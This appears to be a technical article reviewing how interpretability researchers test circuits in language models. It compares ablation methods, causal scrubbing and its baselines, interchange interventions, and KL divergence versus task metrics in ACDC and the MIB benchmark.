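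The percentage also depended on smaller details. It rose with the number of reference sentences behind each average, and it varied with which of the two names came first. It was also higher when Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each sentence and then averaged, instead of dividing one average by the other. Across individual sentences, the middle half of the percentages spanned up to 50 points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Small denominators could produce such outliers. If the right name scores only 0.01 higher than the other name in the intact model but 1 higher in the circuit, the circuit recovers 10,000%.

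The "docstring" circuit comes from a four-layer transformer that predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. With edge ablation, the circuit gave far more correct answers under mean ablation than under resampling. Limiting it to the token positions in its published description lowered its score under both node and edge ablation, so important computation probably also happens in the circuit at other positions.

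The third circuit, in the model Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. With everything mean-ablated, the model was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. With everything resampled, it was never right, because the replacement activations came from an athlete in a different sport and pointed to a wrong answer. The circuit's accuracy under resampling was also 0%. This result does not refute the researchers who found the circuit, because they only wanted to find where the model recalls the fact.

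More recent measurements show the same sensitivity on the normalised scale. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored hand-made circuits and circuits from two automated methods, ACDC and EAP-IG, under three ablations. ACDC removes edges one at a time if their removal barely changes the output, and EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate the importance of edges.

| Task and circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
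|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, hand-made (26 heads) | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| Indirect object, ACDC (402 edges) | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| Indirect object, EAP-IG (6,498 edges) | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Docstring, hand-made (8 heads) | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Docstring, ACDC (129 edges) | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |

The choice of ablation can change which circuit looks better. On the docstring task, the hand-made circuit is much closer to 1 than the ACDC circuit under mean ablation, the ACDC circuit is closer under resampling, and the two hardly differ under optimal ablation.

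Some results hold across different replacement values. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating certain heads restored ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to each input. That experiment ablated only a few heads, whereas a test of a small circuit ablates nearly the whole model. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which shrinks circuits by further training, also found results consistent with greater sensitivity to the replacement when more edges are ablated.

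### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues looked for a correct ablation method using tiny transformers compiled from known programs. One of these models outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". It uses an edge from the input to an attention head only to get the position of each token. Resampling preserves this information because positions are the same for every input of the same length, so a circuit tested this way does not need the edge. Under zero ablation the circuit does need it, because zeroing the edge removes the position information. The edge has the same role as component B in the "no 000" model.

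Earlier researchers counted the edge as part of the correct circuit and tested three search algorithms based on resampling, none of which fully recovered that circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead counted only the edges that matter under resampling as part of the correct circuit, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

They concluded that a set of inputs does not define a best circuit on its own, because "the ablation partly determines the task". For the indirect-object sentences, mean ablation suits someone who asks how the model picks the right name, taking as given that it outputs a name, while zero ablation suits someone who also asks how the model knows to output a name at all.

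This argument is convincing for the choice between zero and mean ablation, since each tests something different about the model. It does not justify the variation they found from changing the number of reference sentences or the order of averaging. These do not correspond to different tasks, so a score that depends on them is less reliable. Other choices depend on what researchers claim about the circuit. Miller and colleagues say that researchers who describe a circuit by its edges or token positions should ablate at that same level.

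### The case for optimal ablation

Li and Janson think one choice of replacement is best, at least for measuring how important a component is. They ask how well the model could have done without the component. A replacement can lower performance in two ways. *Deletion* removes information that later components needed. *Spoofing* adds misleading information. For example, if we replace the output of a head that detects names with its output on another sentence, later heads may use the wrong name. Only the harm from deletion measures the component's importance.

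To keep spoofing to a minimum, optimal ablation replaces component $A$ with the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}\, L\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

Here $M_A(X, a)$ is the model's output on input $X$ with $A$ set to $a$, and $L$ measures how far this is from the intact model's output. Because $a^*$ is constant, it cannot carry information about the particular input. No other replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower expected loss, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average over the losses of constants, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Any additional loss under zero, mean or independent resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing. The proof does not cover counterfactual inputs, because these depend on the test input and may carry information about it.

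For the median component of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, the loss under optimal ablation was 89% lower than under zero ablation, 67% lower than under mean ablation and 82% lower than under resampling. For circuits of 1,000 edges, it was 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. Measured this way, small circuits account for much more of the model's behaviour than they did in earlier tests.

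Hand-made circuits also compare better with automatically found ones under optimal ablation. Under the other ablations, automated searches found indirect-object circuits that were smaller than the hand-made one and had 84–85% less loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-made one had only 29% less. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method, because the hand-made circuit came from careful study of the model. But their argument assumes that the hand-made circuit is good, which is what the score is supposed to test.

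Li and Janson have to find the constants for optimal ablation by training, and the best constants depend on the circuit. ACDC tests too many circuits to retrain the constants for each one. Optimal ablation also does not remove all spoofing, because any constant may still carry information to later components. The proof applies to the loss, not the normalised score. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the hand-made indirect-object circuit scored 0.906 under optimal ablation and 0.956 under mean ablation. The constants had brought the output probabilities as close as possible to the model's, which does not necessarily raise the logit difference.

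Optimal ablation also doesn't answer Miller and colleagues' objection. A constant can still cause later components to output a name, because a name is correct for every sentence in the test. Studying how the model decides to output a name requires a replacement that removes this information. Li and Janson's method is a good way to measure what a component contributes on a given set of inputs, but researchers still have to decide whether that is what they want to measure.

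### Which ablations researchers use now

Comparisons between methods mostly use resampling with counterfactual inputs. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that gives every test input a fixed counterfactual, because the counterfactual largely defines the task. They prefer resampling because it gives the component a value it would have on some input. They calculate the normalised score at many circuit sizes so that the result does not depend on one arbitrary cutoff. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, used the same scoring for all the circuits that competing teams submitted. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, calls counterfactual resampling the standard procedure. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also resamples the edges outside a circuit.

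A shared standard makes scores comparable, but it favours circuits found with the same ablation. In Mueller and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 small, indirect-object circuits found using counterfactual values had a distance of 0.03 from the model, where 0 is perfect. The same method with mean or optimal values gave distances of 0.29 and 0.30. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the counterfactual search used nearly the same conditions as the test. They also used a version of optimal ablation that needs less computation, because the full method takes too long on large models.

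Mean ablation remains common in work on parts smaller than attention heads. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) both use it with the normalised score. Zero ablation is less common now, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used it for its main experiments and repeated them with mean ablation as a check. *CircuitKIT* reports separate scores for counterfactual patching and outright ablation.

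A circuit can fail completely under an ablation that its discoverers did not use, so checks of this kind are worthwhile. *Circuit Condensation* used resampling ablation throughout. Under mean ablation, its docstring circuits fell to zero accuracy in two language models, while a circuit in a third still reached 92%.

Geng and colleagues measured how often the choice of ablation changes which circuit looks best. They made many variants of published circuits, all of the same size, and compared them in pairs to see whether the higher-scoring circuit also reproduced more of the model's answers on new inputs. When the task was to complete a span of years with a later year, the higher score went to the wrong circuit in 4.4% of pairs under resampling, 6.2% under mean ablation and 53.4% under zero ablation. On the indirect-object task, the figures were 6.1%, 24.7% and 19.5%, in the same order. The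 comparison favours resampling because they also used it to count the reproduced answers, so the results are better evidence that circuit rankings depend on the ablation than that resampling is right.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because unusual activations should harm a model far more often than they help it. Scores such as the ACDC circuit's 1.167 are a reason to doubt this, since that circuit had a larger logit difference under mean ablation than the whole model did. The paper also checks that removing its circuits destroys performance, and reports that they are far from maximally faithful. In early trials, even one of the two requirements of causal scrubbing was much harder for them to meet than mean ablation.

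## Causal scrubbing as a test of what each part computes

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests which parts belong in it, but not the explanation of what each part does. If Wang and colleagues had mixed up the roles of the heads in the indirect-object circuit, the circuit's score would have been the same. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a test that also checks the roles.

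Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, reasoned that if a component passes on only one fact about the input, such as whether a name occurs twice, then its activation on any other input that shares this fact should work equally well. They therefore swap activations between such inputs and measure how much of the model's performance remains.

### From a hypothesis to a set of swaps

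A hypothesis in causal scrubbing consists of three things:

- $G$ is the model, drawn as a graph. Its nodes are calculations, and its arrows show which results feed into which calculations.
- $I$ is a smaller graph of computations that a person can understand.
- $c$ is a map that assigns each node of $I$ to a node of $G$ and preserves the arrows.

Researchers may rewrite $G$ in any way that leaves its output unchanged on the dataset. Nodes and arrows of $G$ with no counterpart in $I$ count as unimportant.

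Take a made-up model that classifies strings of four symbols by the "no 000" rule. Component P checks whether the first three symbols are 000, and component Q checks the last three. A final component V rejects the string if P or Q answers yes. Only 0000, 0001 and 1000 contain 000, and the model gets all 16 strings right. The correct hypothesis has one node for each of these checks and one for the verdict. To scrub the model under this hypothesis, we work backwards from the output:

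1. Draw a reference string, say 1000, and keep its correct label, "reject".
2. For V, draw a string with the same verdict, say 0001.
3. For P, draw a string that agrees with 0001 on whether the first three symbols are 000, say 0000. For Q, separately draw one that agrees with 0001 on the last three, say 1011.
4. Continue back to the input. P gets its first three symbols from 0000, but its fourth symbol comes from a random string because the hypothesis treats that symbol as unimportant to P. Q gets 011 and a random first symbol.
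5. Run the components forwards. P answers yes, Q answers no, and V rejects. Compare this with the label from step 1, and average the loss over many reference strings.

The swaps did no harm here. If they had, P or Q would have been passing on something the hypothesis leaves out. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, another write-up of the same work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues prove that this procedure mixes inputs as randomly as possible while every node of $I$ still receives the combinations of values it normally would.

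Causal scrubbing only tests whether researchers have sorted the inputs into the right groups. They do not have to specify how a component encodes its value. "The first three symbols are 000" and "the first three symbols are not 000" sort strings into the same two groups, so the test cannot show which of them a component represents.

Each path through the model gets its own input, and in the worst case the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. A large hypothesis can therefore take a lot of computation to test.

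### Loss recovered and its baseline

Chan and colleagues express the result as the *loss recovered*:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the intact model's loss, and $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the loss after the swaps. $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss when the researchers randomly reassign the correct labels, which corresponds to the hypothesis that the model's output is unrelated to its input. The percentage can be negative or exceed 100%, and Chan and colleagues warn against reading it as a real fraction.

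Suppose someone wrongly hypothesizes that P only checks whether the first two symbols are 00. Scrubbing then treats 0001 and 0011 as equivalent for P, although P outputs yes for one and no for the other. If the loss is the share of wrong answers, the scrubbed loss over all 16 strings is 14.4%. Shuffled labels give a loss of 30.5%, and the intact model makes no errors, so this hypothesis recovers 53% of the loss.

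A machine that accepted every string would be wrong on only three of the 16, or 18.8%, and would score 38% on the same scale, so that result is weaker evidence of partial success than it may seem. Chan and colleagues knew that the shuffled baseline is worse than an uninformed but sensible guess, but they chose it because they wanted to explain why the model makes its particular guesses.

### Balanced parentheses

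The first case study was of a transformer with three layers of two heads each, which classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The team tested it on random strings, 26% of which were balanced, and it classified 99.99% of all the strings correctly, with a loss of 0.0003.

A string is balanced if it contains as many opening as closing parentheses and the nesting depth never becomes negative along the way. From earlier work, the team believed that the model carried out both checks. Two heads (the "count heads" below) compared the numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and a third (the "depth head") checked the depth from right to left. The team formalised this account and then made it more specific in several ways:

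| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| The count heads check for equal numbers, and the depth head checks the depth | 88% |
| The count heads also check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis | 93% |
| In addition, the count heads get the proportion of opening parentheses from a particular first-layer head | 88% |
| The 93% hypothesis, with the depth head combining a separate check at each position | 84% |
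| All of these together | 72% |

The first two rows show that a slightly wrong hypothesis can easily pass. The first hypothesis left out the count heads' response to strings that start with a closing parenthesis, but it still scored 88% because the feature it used agrees with the correct one on most strings. If the team had tested only that version, they would not have found the mistake from the score.

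For the third row, the team also predicted that the first-layer head stores the proportion along one direction in the residual stream. They rewrote the head's output as the predicted vector plus a remainder and swapped the remainder freely between strings. The score barely changed, which is good evidence for the prediction. As a control, they replaced the head's output with its output on a random string. This should have destroyed the information about the count, but the score only fell from 88% to 84%.

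The baseline explains why the drop was so small. Under shuffled labels, the model is wrong on 39% of strings, and because it is extremely confident, each error has a loss of about 11, which brings the average to 4.30. A constant guess that every string has a 26% chance of being balanced has a loss of only 0.57, which corresponds to 87% on this scale. The final hypothesis had a loss of 1.22, more than twice that of the constant guess.

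The researchers later acknowledged this and said they should have reported the comparison, but they still thought the result was meaningful. The scrubbed model remains very confident, so its errors are penalized heavily, and they expected that rescaling its confidence would make it perform much better than a constant guess. They may well be right, but they gave no measurement to support this prediction. The scores are therefore most useful for comparing hypotheses about the same model, and a score of 72% does not mean that the hypothesis explains 72% of what the model does.

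The drop to 72% is also hard to attribute to one mistake. The final hypothesis feeds up to 51 different strings into a single run, 42 of them into the depth head. This head detects violations at any position, so one unsuitable replacement can make it classify the string as unbalanced. In the fourth hypothesis, the team had already corrected for the first-layer head giving some attention to earlier parentheses as well as later ones. Without this correction, the score was 77%.

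### Induction in a small language model

The second study, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, examined a two-layer language model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLP layers. An *induction head* helps the model repeat a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. If a text contains "Dursley" and later "Durs", the head attends to the token that followed "urs" the first time and raises the probability of "ley".

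An attention head uses three signals to do this. It compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier position to decide where to attend, and it then copies over a *value* from there. The standard account of induction has three parts:

- The query comes directly from the current token, "urs".
- The key comes from a *previous-token head* in the first layer, which marks "ley" as a token that follows "urs".
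- The value comes directly from the token "ley".

The researchers tested the model on web text at points where induction often helps. For the baseline, they fed an unrelated text to only the two induction heads, which differs from the baseline in the parenthesis study. This raised the loss from 0.160 in the intact model to 0.213. Loss recovered here is the share of this 0.053 gap that a hypothesis closes, so it measures how well the hypothesis explains the induction heads' contribution, not the whole model.

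| Hypothesis | Query only | Key only | Value only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let queries and keys draw on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. As 2, but treat three of those heads as attending only to the current token when forming queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

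The standard account does badly, mainly because of the query. First-layer heads also attend to the current token and so change the representation that the induction heads read. The first refinement includes this effect but takes each head's attention pattern from an unrelated text, so it captures only the head's typical behaviour. The second lets the induction heads match several tokens in a row, which the researchers suspected would make them respond more strongly.

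The third refinement scored highest, recovering 91%, but it left four heads intact and so explained little about what they do. The researchers had noticed that three of these heads mostly attend to copies of the current token. Since first-layer heads read the tokens directly, this has the same effect as attending to the current token. The fourth refinement treats the three heads as if they attended to the current token and swaps only their deviation from this. It recovers 86% (89% in the study's introduction), but the researchers preferred it to the third because it was more specific.

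In these tests, every node of $I$ passed on its whole input. The researchers therefore tested which paths carry important information, and to some extent how attention works along them, but did not assign features such as "the string starts with an opening parenthesis" to components. This makes the induction study closer to path ablation than the parenthesis study was.

Variengien, who had worked on the indirect-object circuit with Wang and colleagues, later applied a similar test to it. He kept all the MLP layers and the circuit's heads, but restricted each head's queries, keys and values to the published connections. He ran everything else on a sentence with the same template but random names. Buck Shlegeris, who coauthored the work on causal scrubbing, described the results as mediocre.

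### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

A hypothesis can score well by being vague. If $I$ has a single node for the model's final answer, the only permitted swaps exchange one answer for another of the same kind. In the parenthesis study, swaps under such a hypothesis left the model's loss unchanged, so the hypothesis scored 100%. Chan and colleagues prefer the more specific hypothesis when scores are equal, but they had no good way to build this preference into the score. One idea they considered was a budget for how much a hypothesis may restrict the swaps.

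A vague hypothesis can also fit networks that use different algorithms. For "no 000", a single node labelled "contains 000" fits both a network that tracks a state from left to right and one that checks every group of three symbols at once. To distinguish them, researchers have to give the intermediate steps their own nodes. A hypothesis with separate nodes for P and Q would fail on a network where no components carry out those two checks.

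Redwood Research names several other limits. Two features that always occur together in the dataset permit the same swaps, so the test cannot distinguish them. The test also needs other inputs that share a feature exactly. If only one text in the dataset has a particular name at three given positions, there is nothing to swap it with. And if a component encodes a continuous quantity, causal scrubbing does not allow swaps between nearly equal values. The team had worked on a version in which the hypothesis gives a probability for each swap, but conceptual problems remained.

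A more serious problem is that errors can cancel when the score is an average. Consider a program that adds several numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and then wrongly adds 2 to the total. Its average error is 2. Suppose a hypothesis treats the last number as irrelevant, which is false. Scrubbing then picks that number at random:

| Correct last number | Number after the swap | Share of cases | Error |
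|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 25% | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Checking the loss on each input would immediately show that the hypothesis is false. Researchers at Redwood had also begun to look at losses on individual inputs.

A scrubbed model can even outperform the original, as a game in the method's appendix shows. The original model is asked for the last bit of a number's hash, which it cannot work out. In easy mode, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model guesses. In hard mode, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so it answers "I don't know" for 0 points. If the two modes are equally common, it averages 0.25 points.

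Suppose someone hypothesises that the model gives its usual guess in easy mode and the correct answer in hard mode. Scrubbing a hard case then replaces the model's output with its output on a case that has the same hypothesised answer. Half the time, that case is an easy one where the model's guess matches the hard case's correct bit. The scrubbed model therefore averages 5 points in hard mode and 0.25 in easy mode, or about 2.6 overall. This is ten times the real model's score, and the extra points come from the correct answers contained in the hypothesis.

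The effect was milder in the parenthesis study. When the team made the 77% hypothesis more specific by drawing four terms of the depth head's input from different strings, its score rose to 84%. They did not accept this as an improvement, because mixing the terms had probably diluted signals that would otherwise have made the head's output indicate an unbalanced string.

### The adversarial variant

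Redwood Research replied that in such cases the hypothesis is at fault because it omits an important correlation. The researchers compare an explanation to an argument that, unlike a mathematical proof, later arguments can overturn. They suspected that no efficient test could reject every false hypothesis, and instead proposed a contest in which an *adversary* may add details to the hypothesis. The combined hypothesis permits a swap only if both the original and the added details permit it. If an addition changes the score a lot, the original left out something important.

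In the guessing game, the adversary would add that the mode matters. Scrubbing could then swap hard cases only with other hard cases, and the scrubbed model's score in hard mode would fall from 5 to 0. In the parenthesis study, the adversary could require all four terms to come from the same string, which would bring the score back to 77%.

This does not catch every error. In the addition example, no added detail helps, because within any group the adversary defines, swapping 1 for −1 is exactly as likely as the reverse, so the gains and losses still cancel. A stricter adversary could choose the worst permitted swap instead of drawing one at random. If it always replaces the last number with 1, the average error rises from 2 to 3 and the false hypothesis fails.

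The stricter version addresses another weakness of causal scrubbing, that random swaps may rarely include the damaging ones. One of the method's authors later regretted presenting it as *the* test of a hypothesis, and preferred to describe it as deriving one strong prediction that researchers can check. A true hypothesis should survive any set of permitted swaps, so there is no reason to check only random ones. But a single bad swap can dominate a worst-case score, so the score may be less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is.

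The adversarial method lets both sides rewrite the model's graph, but there was no general way to combine two hypotheses that rest on incompatible rewrites.

### Swaps that should change the answer

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave performance intact. Atticus Geiger and colleagues had already developed a related test that also makes swaps that should change the output. They call the framework *causal abstraction* and the swap an *interchange intervention*. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces the method to a 2020 study of how transformers judge whether one sentence follows from another.

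In an interchange intervention, researchers run the network on one input but replace a component's activation with the one it has on a second input. They make the same change in the explanation by giving the corresponding node the value it has on the second input. Then they check whether the network's output matches the explanation's.

Researchers could run the "no 000" model on 1011 but replace P's activation with the one from 0001. According to the explanation, the first check should then return yes, changing the verdict from "accept" to "reject". If the model rejects the string, the experiment supports the claim that P performs the first check.

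The difference matters when a component carries information that the model doesn't use. Suppose the "no 000" model has a fourth component, E, which also detects 000 but to which V gives no weight. A hypothesis in which V relies on P, Q and E passes causal scrubbing, because replacing E's activation never changes the output. It fails an interchange intervention that gives E its activation from 0001 while the model runs on 1011, because the hypothesis predicts "reject" but the model still accepts.

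A reader of the original post suggested adding swaps of this kind to causal scrubbing. The reply was that this might be a good idea, but that such swaps can put the model into a state that no real input produces, where it might behave strangely even if the hypothesis is correct for ordinary inputs. This concern is fair and applies to interchange interventions generally. It also applies to causal scrubbing itself, which combines activations from dozens of inputs in one run.

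Causal scrubbing also differs from causal abstraction in that it gives every path its own copy of the input, and the two methods sometimes accept different hypotheses. With both methods, researchers have to choose which hypotheses to test and may miss the structure in the network if they choose the wrong ones, a limitation Stanford AI Lab describes for interchange interventions.

### What became of the method

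A few months after causal scrubbing was published, one co-author wrote in a comment that they no longer knew how to interpret the scores. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but the co-author couldn't tell from the actual scores whether the explanations missed minor details or were too incomplete to be useful. They proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail.

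Shlegeris later wrote that the work's main contribution was its negative results, which had led the team to give up interpretability research. He still considered the score the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. He thought few others had adopted it because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look unimpressive, which he believed they are. Another commenter pointed to successful uses on very small models, including a check of a published account of how a network does modular arithmetic. According to one of its authors, causal scrubbing also inspired ACDC, the automated search for circuits.

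More recent work has taken up parts of the approach. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) includes causal scrubbing among the methods its theory unifies. Mueller and colleagues' circuit benchmark treats activations outside a circuit much as causal scrubbing treats unimportant parts, but it does not swap activations inside the circuit.

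## Matching the model or doing the task

Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, tests an explanation of a model by swapping activations in ways that should preserve the model's behaviour if the explanation is right. Researchers usually score the scrubbed model by its loss on the correct labels, so it scores better when it gets more answers right, even if the intact model would have given different answers. Many ablation tests of circuits also reward correct answers in this way. Zhou's dilemma about extracted rules therefore applies to circuits too, because an explanation cannot both match the network and be right where the network is wrong.

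### Task metrics and divergences

A *task metric* compares the circuit's output with the right answer. Accuracy, loss and logit difference are task metrics. A *divergence* compares the circuit's output with the intact model's and ignores the right answer. The usual choice is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(M \,\|\, C) = \sum_t M(t \mid x) \,\ln \frac{M(t \mid x)}{C(t \mid x)}$$

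where $M(t \mid x)$ and $C(t \mid x)$ are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token $t$ on input $x$. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Researchers average it over many inputs. It plays the role that fidelity plays for automata, but it also registers differences in confidence.

A task metric can stay the same while the output changes a lot. On the "Mary and John" sentences, where GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56, Wang and colleagues also measured an average probability of 49% for the right name. About half the probability therefore went to tokens that the logit difference ignores. Suppose these averages describe a single sentence, and a circuit lowers the logits of both names by 3. The logit difference is still 3.56, so the circuit matches the model exactly on that metric. But the right name's probability falls from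 49% to about 5%, and the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's is 0.86.

### Parts that beat the whole

The indirect-object circuit contains two heads, in the last two layers of GPT-2 small, that make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues call them *negative name mover heads*. Like the heads that copy the right name to the output, they attend to names, but they lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. When the researchers replaced either head's direct contribution with its contribution on a sentence with random names, the logit difference rose.

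Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge its predictions. In a choice between two names, cutting the logit difference from 5 to 3 raises the loss by 0.04 when the preferred name is right and lowers it by 1.96 when that name is wrong, so the cut reduces the average loss if the model is wrong more than about 2% of the time. Heads that look harmful on the test sentences could therefore have been useful on the more varied text the model learned from, although nobody has shown that this is why they exist.

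The simpler circuit that came within 0.1 of the model's average logit difference left out both of these heads and the backup heads. Dropping heads that oppose the right name raises the logit difference, which can offset losses elsewhere in the average.

Removing a harmful part can push a normalised score above 100%, but there are other possible causes. The published circuit includes both negative heads, yet it still scored above 100% in some of the tests by Miller and colleagues. The replacement activations may have favoured the correct name, or weakened the two heads by changing their inputs. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average, because very high and very low scores can cancel out in the average.

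A small network trained on arithmetic gives a cleaner example. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 113, meaning that it outputs the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They found that the network represents the numbers as angles and adds them by rotation. The logit it gives to a possible answer $c$ is approximately

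$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

with a fitted weight $\alpha_k$ for each of these five "key frequencies". If $c$ is the right answer, every cosine equals 1. For other values of $c$, the cosines partly cancel. This formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits.

Nanda and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of the network to see whether the rest could do the task:

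| What they tested | Loss |
|---|---|
| Intact network | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The formula in place of the logits | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Only the terms for $a+b$ at the key frequencies in the MLP neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Only the ten directions in the MLP activations that carry those terms to the output | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Everything in the MLP activations except those ten directions | 5.27 |

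Four of the simplified networks had 50% to 80% less loss than the original. The last one did worse than a uniform guess, which has a loss of 4.73. These results are strong evidence that the network relies on the key frequencies and little else.

Keeping only the key frequencies in the logits cut the loss by 70%, but the improvement is tiny on a normalised scale. If a uniform guess scores 0% and the full network scores 100%, keeping only those frequencies scores about 100.000004%. The network was already almost certain of the right answer, so it had very little room to improve, and matching its outputs was nearly the same as being right.

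Earlier in training, matching the network and doing the task were not the same. The network first memorised its training pairs. Between about epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the loss calculated from the key frequencies alone began to fall, while the full network's loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the general method was forming inside the network before the network's answers showed it. Later, weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) removed the memorised solution.

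During that period, a circuit made of the key frequencies would have matched the addition rule well but predicted the network's answers on new pairs poorly. It resembles the automaton for Tomita's third language, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues extracted from a network that got nine in ten long strings wrong. However, Nanda and colleagues chose the key frequencies by studying the finished network, so someone who saw only the half-trained one might not have found them.

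### Why ACDC uses KL divergence

An automated search for circuits needs a measure to decide what to keep, so the choice of measure affects which circuit it finds. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, a search that removes an edge if doing so raises the KL divergence from the intact model by less than a threshold $\tau$.

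Conmy and colleagues also tried other criteria. An early version that maximised the logit difference produced circuits whose logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run, while the model's was about 3.55. Matching the model's value instead makes the final circuit depend on the order in which the search visits the edges. Removing a helpful head counts as an improvement when the current circuit is at 5.0, because it brings the logit difference closer to 3.55, but counts as harm when the circuit is at 1.5. A third criterion, which removed an edge if the logit difference changed little at that step, did even worse on the indirect-object task than maximising the logit difference.

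KL divergence avoids the overshoot because it cannot fall below zero, so a lower value always means a closer match. It also works for any next-token prediction without labels, whereas researchers must name a right and a wrong token to calculate a logit difference.

To compare the measures, Conmy and colleagues checked how well each search recovered the edges of circuits that people had found by hand. In the table, a score of 1 means that the search ranked every hand-found edge above every other edge:

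| Task | ACDC with KL divergence | ACDC with the task metric |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| Later year | 0.853 | 0.461 |
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.589 |

The advantage is large on two of the tasks. The original researchers had judged these circuits by task metrics, so the comparison did not obviously favour KL divergence. But the result depends on the search method. A method that ranks components by gradients recovered the indirect-object edges better with the task metric (0.836) than with KL divergence (0.789). Conmy and colleagues call KL divergence the "least flawed" measure they tried and decline to draw a general conclusion. They also warn that the hand-made circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and miss important ones.

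A circuit search can also miss the negative heads. If it maximises the logit difference, it favours removing them, because that raises the score. KL divergence penalises their removal, since it changes the output, but ACDC still recovered them only at very small thresholds because their effect was too small to pass larger ones.

### Performance and closeness in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

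Mueller and colleagues pointed out that researchers use "faithfulness" for two different aims. Some want to find the components that improve performance on a task, while others want every component with a noticeable effect, including those that hurt performance. Some studies search for circuits with one aim and score them by the other. Mueller and colleagues considered both aims valid and gave each its own score in their benchmark.

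Both scores start from the normalised faithfulness score $f$, using the logit difference between the right answer and the answer that would be right for the counterfactual input. If $C_k$ is the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a share $k$ of the model's edges, then

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A higher *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is better, and the best *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) is 0. Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and estimate the areas from these points. They suggest using CPR to find what promotes a behaviour, and CMD to explain the whole algorithm behind it, including unwanted behaviour.

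The two scores are more closely related than their descriptions suggest. If $f$ never exceeds 1, then CMD is simply 1 − CPR, and both rank all methods identically. In general,

$$\text{CMD} = 1 - \text{CPR} + 2\int_0^1 \max\big(f(C_k) - 1,\; 0\big)\,dk$$

so the scores give separate information only when some circuits outperform the model. For example, a method whose circuits score 0.8 at every size has a CPR of 0.8, and one whose circuits score 1.2 has a CPR of 1.2. Their CMD is 0.2 in both cases.

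On the benchmark, Uniform Gradient Sampling, a method that learns which edges to keep while preserving the model's behaviour, was competitive with the best methods on CMD but less so on CPR. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the method does not look specifically for components that help with the task. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, its circuits had a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.75 for randomly chosen ones.

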